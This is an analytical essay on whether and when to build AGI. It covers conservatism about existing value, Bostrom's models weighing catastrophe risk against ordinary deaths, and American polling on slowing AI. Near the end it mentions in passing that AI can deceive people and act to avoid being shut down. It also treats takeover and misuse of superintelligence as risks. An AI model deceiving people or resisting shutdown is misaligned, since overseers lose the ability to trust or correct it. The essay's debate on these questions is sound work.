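Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it and reused the material for a statue of Eve that everyone agreed would be finer. Cohen's view implies that he should leave David alone. They contrast David's own value with the value a thing has because of its relation to someone. A woman who values her wedding dress because she was married in it has no reason to exchange it for a more beautiful one. Cohen recognises both kinds of value. He also thinks that people should accept some things as given and not try to control them. He imagines a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect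 artificial substitutes, and he calls the scene ghastly. He would not even use genetics to remove all of humanity's faults, such as envy, partly because they help make us the creatures we cherish.

It is fairly easy to apply this to AGI. Take a translator who has spent thirty years learning how Hungarian poets use rhythm. An AGI that translated better than she does wouldn't erase her knowledge, and she could go on translating for pleasure, as people still play chess although computers beat them. But nobody would need her to do it. If she values being someone whom readers rely on, she has lost that, and neither better translations nor a generous income would give it back. A doctor or a town councillor might feel the same way. (Whether AGI would in fact take such work from people is uncertain.)

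People might also lose a world they understand. Today, if you want to know why a bridge stands up or why a law says what it does, you can usually find a person who knows. One exception is the proof that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries distinct on any map, which mathematicians have relied on computers for since 1976 because it involves too many cases to check by hand. If AGI designed the medicines and drafted the laws as well, people could live very comfortably among things that no person had worked out. An AGI might be an excellent teacher, but most of us would be taking its word for how our own society works.

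Cohen's argument applies only to what people have reason to cherish. If a truck driver values his job only for the wages, an equal income from elsewhere would make up for losing it. Kass remarks in passing that many people spend much of their time on activities they find neither pleasant nor fulfilling, and Cohen gives no reason to preserve those, or to preserve cancer.

Other considerations can also outweigh the bias. Cohen allows that it may be right to replace a valuable thing with a much better one, though we should then mourn what we lost. He doesn't say how much better the new thing has to be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on an earlier version of Cohen's paper, quotes him declining to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Cohen's argument is therefore weakest where the promised gains are largest. It could justify turning down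 a slightly better world, but hardly cures for most diseases.

Cohen's bias in favour of preserving existing things of value may even support radical life extension. Pugh and colleagues point out that living people are existing holders of value, so the bias favours prolonging their lives over replacing them with a new generation. Someone who agrees with Cohen therefore has a reason to reject Kass's view that each generation should make way for the next.

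Rival explanations of why existing things have this claim on us lead to different conclusions about AGI. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to things in our lives, and that breaking the attachment hurts. If that is the whole reason, it lasts only as long as somebody is attached, and the translator's grandchildren may never miss her profession. It would then be a reason to introduce AGI slowly, so that people could finish their careers, but not to do without it forever. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that many of Cohen's cases depend on a thing's historical significance. In that case, a craft practised for centuries would keep its claim on us even after everyone who loved it had died.

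### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspect that many people who defend the present state of things are biased towards whatever exists. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group chocolate bars, then let everyone swap. About 90% kept what they had, though chance alone should have given about half of them the gift they liked less. In another study, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and one with an unreliable supply, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

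Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. When someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, we ask her whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts are like that, so she needs a reason to think this one is. If she can't give any, we have grounds to suspect bias. Her view could still be correct, since the test only moves the burden of proof.

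The LessWrong page *Reversal test* applies this to lifespan. If eighty years are too many, because people grow jaded or block the way for the young, we should presumably want to shorten lives to seventy or sixty, but hardly anyone wants that. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, and nobody thinks the rich countries should lower theirs to match. Kass's question about tennis players faces the same objection, since one could equally ask whether they would be happier playing 25% fewer games.

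The answer Kass suggests is that evolution may have set the human lifespan to suit the raising of the next generation. Bostrom and Ord find that this type of answer seldom works, because evolution favours leaving descendants, whether or not they are happy, and shaped us for conditions very unlike our own.

Another possible answer is that the change itself would be too disruptive, for instance to pensions and careers. Bostrom and Ord address this kind of objection with a second thought experiment, about intelligence, which is easy to adapt to lifespan. Suppose pollution is about to take twenty years off everyone's life, and doctors can offset it exactly with a drug that permanently slows ageing. We would surely take the drug. Many years later the pollution starts to clear, so people will now live to a hundred, with all the disruption this involves. Almost nobody would put the pollution back.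 If we would accept the disruption then, it is hard to see why it should stop us from taking the drug in a world that was never polluted.

The test is a much weaker challenge to people who object to very long lives. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because the further the proposed amount is from the present one, the more likely it is that the best amount lies between them. A person can consistently believe that living a hundred years would be better than living eighty, and that living 1,400 would be worse than either. Williams's argument therefore survives the test, but the belief that eighty years is about right fails it unless someone finds a better reason for that belief than evolution.

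The test does even less damage to Cohen, who grants that the replacement might be better and still favours keeping what we have. He would also expect people to resist a change in either direction, since they would lose something they cherish either way, so their resistance is no evidence against him. And a way of life isn't a single quantity that one can turn up or down. Bostrom and Ord come close to accepting the main point when they allow that the students may have kept their mugs because they had grown fond of them, which needn't be irrational. But they insist that an ethical judgement must reflect more than the judge's likes. People's attachments count, but people can misjudge how strong they are, and psychologists have found that we tend to overestimate how long our feelings about a future event will last. The translator may be wrong even if she is certain that she would never get over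 losing her profession.

The test does count against someone who starts from Cohen's argument and concludes that a world with AGI would be worse than ours. Cohen's argument doesn't support that conclusion, so she needs independent reasons for it. If people built their lives around AGI, fifty years later the same bias would favour keeping it.

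## The case that forgoing AGI costs lives

Preserving the world exactly as it is would preserve its cancers and strokes as well as its colleges and crafts. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is more than the population of Italy. Some people therefore object when the risk of AGI is compared, as it often is, with a present in which nothing terrible is happening. They point out that nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century if medicine doesn't change. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

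He made a similar argument long before he applied it to AI. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon that stands for ageing eats thousands of people every day. The people have lived with this for so long that they organise the delivery of victims efficiently and tell one another that the deaths are natural. When they finally build a missile and kill the dragon, their king realises that they could have done it years earlier. The journalist Kelsey Piper applied the idea to AI in *The costs of caution* (2023), arguing that if AI could do the work of human scientists, cures might come far sooner than we expect, so caution also leads to deaths.

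The fable leaves out the hardest part of the AI question, which is that AI might kill everybody it is supposed to save. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to weigh that danger against the deaths that could result from forgoing AI.

### An operation rather than a game of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Some critics of the AI companies compare it to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because someone who declines to play goes home safe. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how much risk she can bear, how much better her life would be afterwards, and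 whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

Waiting is dangerous too, as the surgery analogy implies, but the analogy fits a man of 80 much better than a girl of 10, who would live perhaps another seventy years without the operation. A surgeon also knows roughly how many earlier patients died in surgery, whereas nobody has launched a superintelligence before. A launch would affect everybody at once, including people who had refused it. Whether their refusal should count is a separate question.

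### How much risk a longer life would justify

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this paper, so he counts only people who already exist. Average life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and half of all people are younger than about 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. For life with superintelligence, he uses 1,400 years, a figure for people who have stopped ageing.

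Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, and that a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still leave the average person with an expected 140 years, against 40 without it.

If superintelligence added only twenty years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The general formula also allows for differences in how good life is. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, then launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

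*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

A better quality of life after the launch would raise the limit much more if the extra years were few. If life were twice as good as it is now, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% with the short lifespan, but only from 97% to 98.6% with the long one.

The formula gives so much weight to the prospect of ending ageing that large doubts about that prospect barely change the result. If a successful superintelligence had only an even chance of ending ageing, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the limit would still be 94%. This should make us cautious about the formula. Most of us would want much better evidence before risking everyone's life on a medicine that nobody has invented, and a rule whose result depends so little on the evidence has probably left something out.

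### How long it would be worth waiting

The world could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's basic timing model has four quantities:

- m₀, the mortality hazard before the launch, is 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- m₁, the hazard after a successful launch, is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

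After *t* years, the share of today's people who are still alive is e^(−m₀t) and the catastrophe probability is p₀e^(−rt). The expected remaining years of life for someone alive today are therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the time this person can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years she would then expect to live.

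A little more waiting lets safety work reduce the risk further, but some people die in the meantime. The reduction is always a fixed share of whatever risk remains, so it gets smaller as the system gets safer, until it no longer makes up for the deaths. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero shows that this happens when the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The best time to launch is therefore

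t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the risk is already below that level.

Take a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. The level at which to launch is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The expression in square brackets is 1.074, its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years. That is 8.1 months, the same figure Bostrom prints. (The formula doesn't reproduce every figure in his table. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year it gives 31 years, where he has 14.3, apparently a misprint.)

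If the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, launching at once is best. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because it finishes soon, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

In the 20% case, the launch date makes little difference to life expectancy, which is 1,120 years if AGI launches today, 1,121 if it launches after eight months, and 1,094 if it launches after five years. But waiting five years would reduce the chance of killing everyone from 18.6% to 11.8%. Someone who cared even slightly about anything besides how long present people live, such as whether there would be any later generations, could easily prefer the five-year wait.

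The basic model also makes waiting look more harmful than it is by assuming a constant mortality hazard, and its short waits depend heavily on this simplification. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually, over three times the number Bostrom gives. People have 40 years left on average because few die now and most will die later, but the model applies the same death rate every year. Putting the real death rate of just under 0.8% into the same formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 18.6% to about 6%. In the 20% case, the best wait then becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months, allowing for today's population dying faster as it ages. The limit of 97% is unaffected, since it depends only on averages.

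### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three further assumptions, one at a time. The table shows the best wait when risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions in Bostrom's model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also discounting later years by 3% a year | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
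| Also making life after AGI twice as good | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a year of life thirty years from now counts about 40% as much as this one. An expected 40 years is then worth 18 present years, while an expected 1,400 is worth only about 33, because most of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much. The longer life expectancy is therefore worth less than twice the current one, instead of 35 times as much. In a choice between launching AGI now and never launching it, discounting lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44%.

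Whether anyone should discount their own life in this way is debatable, since a happy year in 2500 will presumably be as pleasant for the person living it as one today. But many people do seem to care less about their distant future, and a contented 60-year-old may find it hard to care much about what she'll be doing at 900.

Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high". This is true if safety improves quickly, but much less so if it improves slowly. When risk falls by only 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best response to a 50% risk from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. For an 80% risk, the best wait grows from 14 years to 76, and most people now alive would die before it ended.

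The better life would be after AGI is launched, the shorter the best wait, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. Beyond a certain point, further improvements make little difference, because once life after the launch would be much better than present life, the main concern is to reach it at all. People can miss it either by dying too early or by launching too early. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future switches from favoring a later launch to favoring an earlier one, since an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

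The last assumption is that each additional year of life matters less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom uses a standard curve from health economics on which doubling a person's remaining life multiplies its value by about 1.67. The coin toss is then worth only about 0.83 times as much as the life she already has, so she would refuse it. The curve comes from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life, and applying it to centuries is a considerable extrapolation.

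Even with this caution built in, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the launch in the model comes before the risk reaches a level most people would call safe. In the last row of the table, the launch comes at a risk of about 18% when the risk began at 20%, and at about 21% when it began at 50% or 80%. If safety work halved the risk every year, the launch would come at about 4%.

### A pause after AGI exists

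In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to be fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers could examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He assumes that risk would fall by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk would roughly halve in the first sixteen months.

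If the fastest safety work is only possible after AGI arrives, that is the best time to pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and that risk falls by a tenth each year until AGI arrives. The best pause after it arrives is then 3.6 months, or 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50% and three years if it is 80%.

If we could also choose when AGI arrives, the best policy in the model's 20% case would be to build it immediately instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10% instead of 8%, but the launch would come four years sooner. This calculation is the basis for the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

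The case for speeding up and then pausing before release depends on the burst of progress being as large after a rushed development as after a careful one. If researchers would use the five years to learn what to look for in the finished system, speeding up would make the pause less productive. Keeping a finished AGI unreleased for over a year would also require either an agreement among rivals or a developer with a lead much longer than today's few months.

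Tests would make the pause more useful. In a further model, the new system's initial probability of causing a catastrophe is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four tests in five, so a single pass shows little, but repeated failures are a clear warning. The best plan is then to launch according to a rule based on the test results rather than on a fixed date. This usually leads to a launch within a year or two if the system began fairly safe, and later if it didn't. The plan also requires whoever controls the system to be willing to act on a bad result, which the model assumes.

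### Priority to the people who are worst off

The best date to launch AGI differs from person to person, which an average can hide. Old and ill people may not live to see a later launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. People who are comfortable and healthy lose less by waiting. Many people think society should give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and Bostrom argues that it is a reason to launch sooner.

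Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait for AGI. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy but doesn't close it.

Who counts as worst off also depends on how we treat age. Bostrom thinks the total length of a person's life is a better measure than the years they have lived so far. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the child has a stronger claim to it merely because he has lived less so far. In rich countries, if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives overall, because the young will benefit from decades of further progress. Giving priority to the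 worst off therefore again favours an earlier date for AGI.

Old people might want to wait to launch AGI for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren might accept a riskier launch for the sake of their grandparents. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

The argument from priority assumes that the worst-off people would receive the benefits. That is far from certain, since farmers in Niger have often waited many years for drugs that patients in Boston already had. If the same happened with treatments for ageing, these farmers would face the danger from AGI from the first day but might die before the treatments reached them.

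### Models with other prizes

In Bostrom's models, most of the gain is additional life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones instead considers the gain from faster economic growth. Jones imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and must decide how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of wiping out humanity.

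How much risk is worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A millionaire may barely notice a doubling of income that would change the life of someone who can't afford heating. If extra income loses its value quickly, a planner soon reaches the point where another year of growth isn't worth another year of danger. The planner can accept much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because a longer life remains valuable to someone who already has everything money can buy.

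On both approaches, therefore, longer life justifies a larger risk than wealth does. Someone who expects AGI to make people rich but not to help them live longer should accept far less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest, especially if she is content with what she has.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a forerunner of Bostrom's timing model, analyzes when a launch would give humanity the best chance of survival. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might remove. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept larger risks. Much of the gap between a few percent and Bostrom's 97% comes from a difference in aims. The ordinary deaths of individuals are the main reason for haste in Bostrom's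 model, but they are not a reason to hurry if the aim is humanity's survival.

### The trade of many lives for a few very long ones

The probability of catastrophe can be read as the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would think such a launch monstrous, but the simple formula would favour it because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people can expect now.

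The objection becomes stronger if humanity's survival has any value of its own. The gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone, whereas the massacre would leave about 240 million people who could have children. On that view the gamble is worse than the massacre, so if the massacre would be wrong, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

Bostrom has three replies. First, the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and he never meant it to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. Second, there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. Third, some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and to them it matters that the massacre makes a few people very fortunate while the rest die.

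The point about inequality is sound, because nobody in the gamble profits from anyone else's death. The distinction between killing and allowing death helps less, because someone has to decide to launch a superintelligence, and a person who launches it knowing that it may kill everyone isn't merely allowing deaths. The first reply answers the charge that Bostrom recommends accepting a 97% risk, but it also means nobody should cite that figure as a reason to go ahead. The timing models have the same problem at lower percentages. A launch with an 18.6% risk of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths as one certain to kill nearly a fifth of humanity.

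### Unshared benefits and fates worse than death

The simple formula also averages over people who might get nothing. If only one person in a hundred received the treatment for ageing, and everyone else lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years. Under the formula, a launch would still be worthwhile at any catastrophe probability below 25%, even though ninety-nine people in a hundred would run that risk for no extra years. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

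Much of this objection would fail if treatments were cheap. A superintelligence that could cure ageing could probably make the cure inexpensive, and governments would have good reason to provide it, since healthy people can work and don't need care. But whoever controlled the system might still choose to withhold the cure.

In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Yet a superintelligence could do exactly what a small group wanted, and the group might use it to rule everyone else permanently. Medicine that could keep people alive for centuries could also prolong their misery. If each year of such a life were as bad as a year of a good life is good, and both lives were equally long, any chance of that outcome would cancel an equal chance of success. Launching would then make sense only if a good outcome were at least three percentage points more likely than a terrible one. A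 50% chance of success, which would be ample if failure meant death, would be too low if failure meant endless servitude.

Rulers with better machines would no longer need anybody's labour, which is one reason to doubt that this would happen. But people have wanted power for its own sake, and a ruler who enjoyed obedience might want subjects even if they were useless to him. We can only guess how likely this is. Bostrom says that because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, the tolerable probability of misalignment could, on his assumptions, be "plausibly as high as 100%". That conclusion follows only if the survivors have lives worth living.

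### What Bostrom claims for his models

Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He planned a second analysis that would also count future generations, but postponed it and says it may never get done. He also excludes considerations that most educated people would find outlandish, such as the moral status of digital minds.

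This is a normal way to do philosophy, but a reader could easily conclude more than the argument supports. "Surgery for a fatal condition" is memorable and sounds like a conclusion about what humanity should do, but the models show only what would be best for present people's lifespans and quality of life under certain assumptions. A person may also want the world to continue after her death, or to live in a world she can understand. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He suggests that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and points out that most people already don't know how their devices work.

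He also denies that the models alone support any policy, because nobody can simply choose the date. A badly designed pause could make matters worse. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, work could move into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A strict worldwide ban would avoid some of these problems, but it would need the kind of enforcement Ball feared, and it could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

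On the last point, he compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait another decade, because a new group would replace them by the time they grew old.

These are only possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some apply much less to a leading company that delays its own system than to a government ban. A company's delay needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is relatively safe but short. He also grants that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

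His models allow for delay if medicine improves without AGI. If we became confident that other research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for a safer launch would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

### The price of a year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for slower AI development, though he has as much reason as anyone to resent delay. His father died a few years before a cure for his illness arrived. Amodei evidently thinks some of AI's benefits can wait while developers make it safer.

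If AGI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths. In a world of eight billion, each percentage point of catastrophe probability adds 80 million expected deaths. On this rough calculation, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by one point, for instance from 25%, the figure Torres attributes to Amodei, to 24%. A two-year delay would have to lower it by slightly more than one and a half points. Counting years of life instead of deaths wouldn't change this much, because if medicine could end ageing, a woman of 80 would have as many years to gain as a child.

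The real number of deaths would probably be lower, since even an excellent drug needs trials and factories before it reaches most patients. But the woman with cancer could still be among those who died during the delay, and a lower risk for everyone else would not compensate her, except insofar as she cares about the people she leaves behind.

It is uncertain whether a year of delay would lower the risk by even one point. It seems likely if researchers have promising work to finish and the leading developers all slow down together. If one company paused alone, a less careful developer might just take the lead, and then the delay would save no one.

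## What people say they want from AI

Most Americans support the slower pace that Amodei calls for. Some opponents of AGI go further and claim that most people don't want AGI at all, and Torres predicts that a public vote would end AI development altogether. Polls can test such claims only if we distinguish four attitudes: thinking AI is developing too fast, wanting developers to slow down, wanting them to stop until they meet some condition, and wanting nobody ever to build AGI. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it to stop.

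### Too fast

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 about the speed of AI's development. In the poll, 64% called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

September's run of security incidents at AI companies, and their own leaders' calls for a slowdown, probably didn't produce this result. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, months before that news, and its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports almost the same figure, 63%. A YouGov poll from 9 to 11 May found 71%.

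Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Another 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", both well below the September figures, while the share who said AI was moving too fast was nearly the same. The two polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people without a firm view may choose "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure".

The poll question is about AI in general, which to most people means chatbots, job cuts and data centres. A woman with cancer might want slower chatbots and faster drug research, but she could give only one answer. It is also easy to mistake a judgement about speed for a demand to slow down. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", although their answer was that it is moving too fast.

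### Slower, but not stopped

Two polls from the same month included a question about slowing AI development. One, by Reuters and Ipsos, surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer, so the majority for slowing down was modest.

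CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few thought AI should stop completely, and that the general view was that it should slow down. Most also thought the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. Many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs.

Slowing down and staying ahead of China are compatible if China slows down too, or if America's lead is big enough. But support for both suggests that people want several things from AI and haven't had to choose among them. When pollsters make them choose, large majorities choose caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters chose careful development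 over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, is probably fairly typical. She uses AI to write assignments for her pupils and is angry that the government doesn't regulate it.

The AI Policy Institute, Colson's think tank, asked about bans directly. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, most of whom preferred safeguards to either a ban or no rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. The institute is not neutral on this issue, and a compromise has an advantage when the alternatives are two extremes.

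In the same survey, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it under no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. So at least some people who say they want a ban are rejecting the particular alternative they were offered, and readers of a poll on AGI need to know what else respondents could have chosen.

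### Never build it

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey comes closest to asking whether people want AGI. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, and described two kinds of AI to them. "Expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, pursues complex goals on its own and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI", which is close to superintelligence, significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all intellectual work.

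Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted development to halt until it was proved safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

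In the autumn of 2025, about one in six Americans (17%) wanted nobody ever to build AGI, while a majority objected to AGI as companies were building it. The AI Policy Institute found similar support, 21%, for an outright ban, though it asked a different question.

We can't tell what the 40% in between would accept. Some might be satisfied by a few years of good test results. Others might keep saying "not yet" indefinitely because they want a certainty that no engineer could provide.

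The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the outcome, since it published the survey alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. The survey's questions offered a reasonable range of answers, but the institute's president, Tegmark, claimed more than the answers supported. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure comes from the survey's finding that only 5% wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But the other 95% includes roughly 11% who were happy for companies to build it through normal business processes, 16% whose answers Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and a few who weren't sure.

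The older poll that Samuel cited shows how reporting can make an answer sound stronger. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, and Vox reported that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* adds that 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. The article describes the question as being about "delaying" superintelligence but then presents the 63% as support for preventing it, and the full headline has people wanting to prevent it from "ever being achieved", which a ten-year delay would not do.

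More recently, just before the American midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But someone could oppose companies building it now and still accept it from the kind of public developer that Lazar and Pascal want, or from the same companies in twenty years.

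Many people also seem resigned to AGI. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 75% expected someone to develop expert-level AI and only 15% expected anything to prevent it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who fears for his job, told the Associated Press, "It's going to evolve." Some people may ask for safeguards because they would rather not have AGI but assume they have no choice. If so, the 17% understates how many people would prefer a world without AGI.

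### How firm and how informed the answers are

Most people have never had to form an opinion on superintelligence, and many respondents probably first heard of it in the survey. Bryson Gillette's description fairly included both supporters' promises of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. It also included the claim that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks. That may well be true, but it could frighten someone who had thought of AGI as a better search engine.

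In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked whether each of six risks, including human extinction, was a good or bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI. Oddly, between 22% and 24% of people called each one a bad reason. A few of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to worry about. But the question is awkward, and a person in a hurry could easily answer "very bad" because extinction would be very bad.

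In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, so at least 37% supported both. These views are compatible, since people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. But neither figure represents support for a worked-out plan, and it would be a mistake to quote the 64% as if they had rejected every milder policy.

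The views of better-informed people might indicate what others would think if they knew more. Bryson Gillette asked adults sixteen questions about what AI can and can't already do. Among the quarter who scored highest, 72% said that nobody should build superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But 91% of the high scorers also thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of the low scorers, so they weren't simply hostile to AI.

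The test partly measures how much bad news about AI a person has heard, which weakens the evidence that informed people are more cautious. It asks, among other things, whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who knows that it can do both has learned two reasons to worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Some of them may be experts, and some may be enthusiasts who overrate their knowledge. The survey doesn't settle what an informed public would want from AGI.

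Many people say they don't know what to expect from AI. A July 2025 Elon University poll of 1,005 American adults found that they were more likely than a group of experts to say they didn't know how AI would affect human abilities. That seems sensible, but it means that a persuasive argument or a serious accident could change many people's minds, and that a poll taken this autumn may not predict next year's opinion well.

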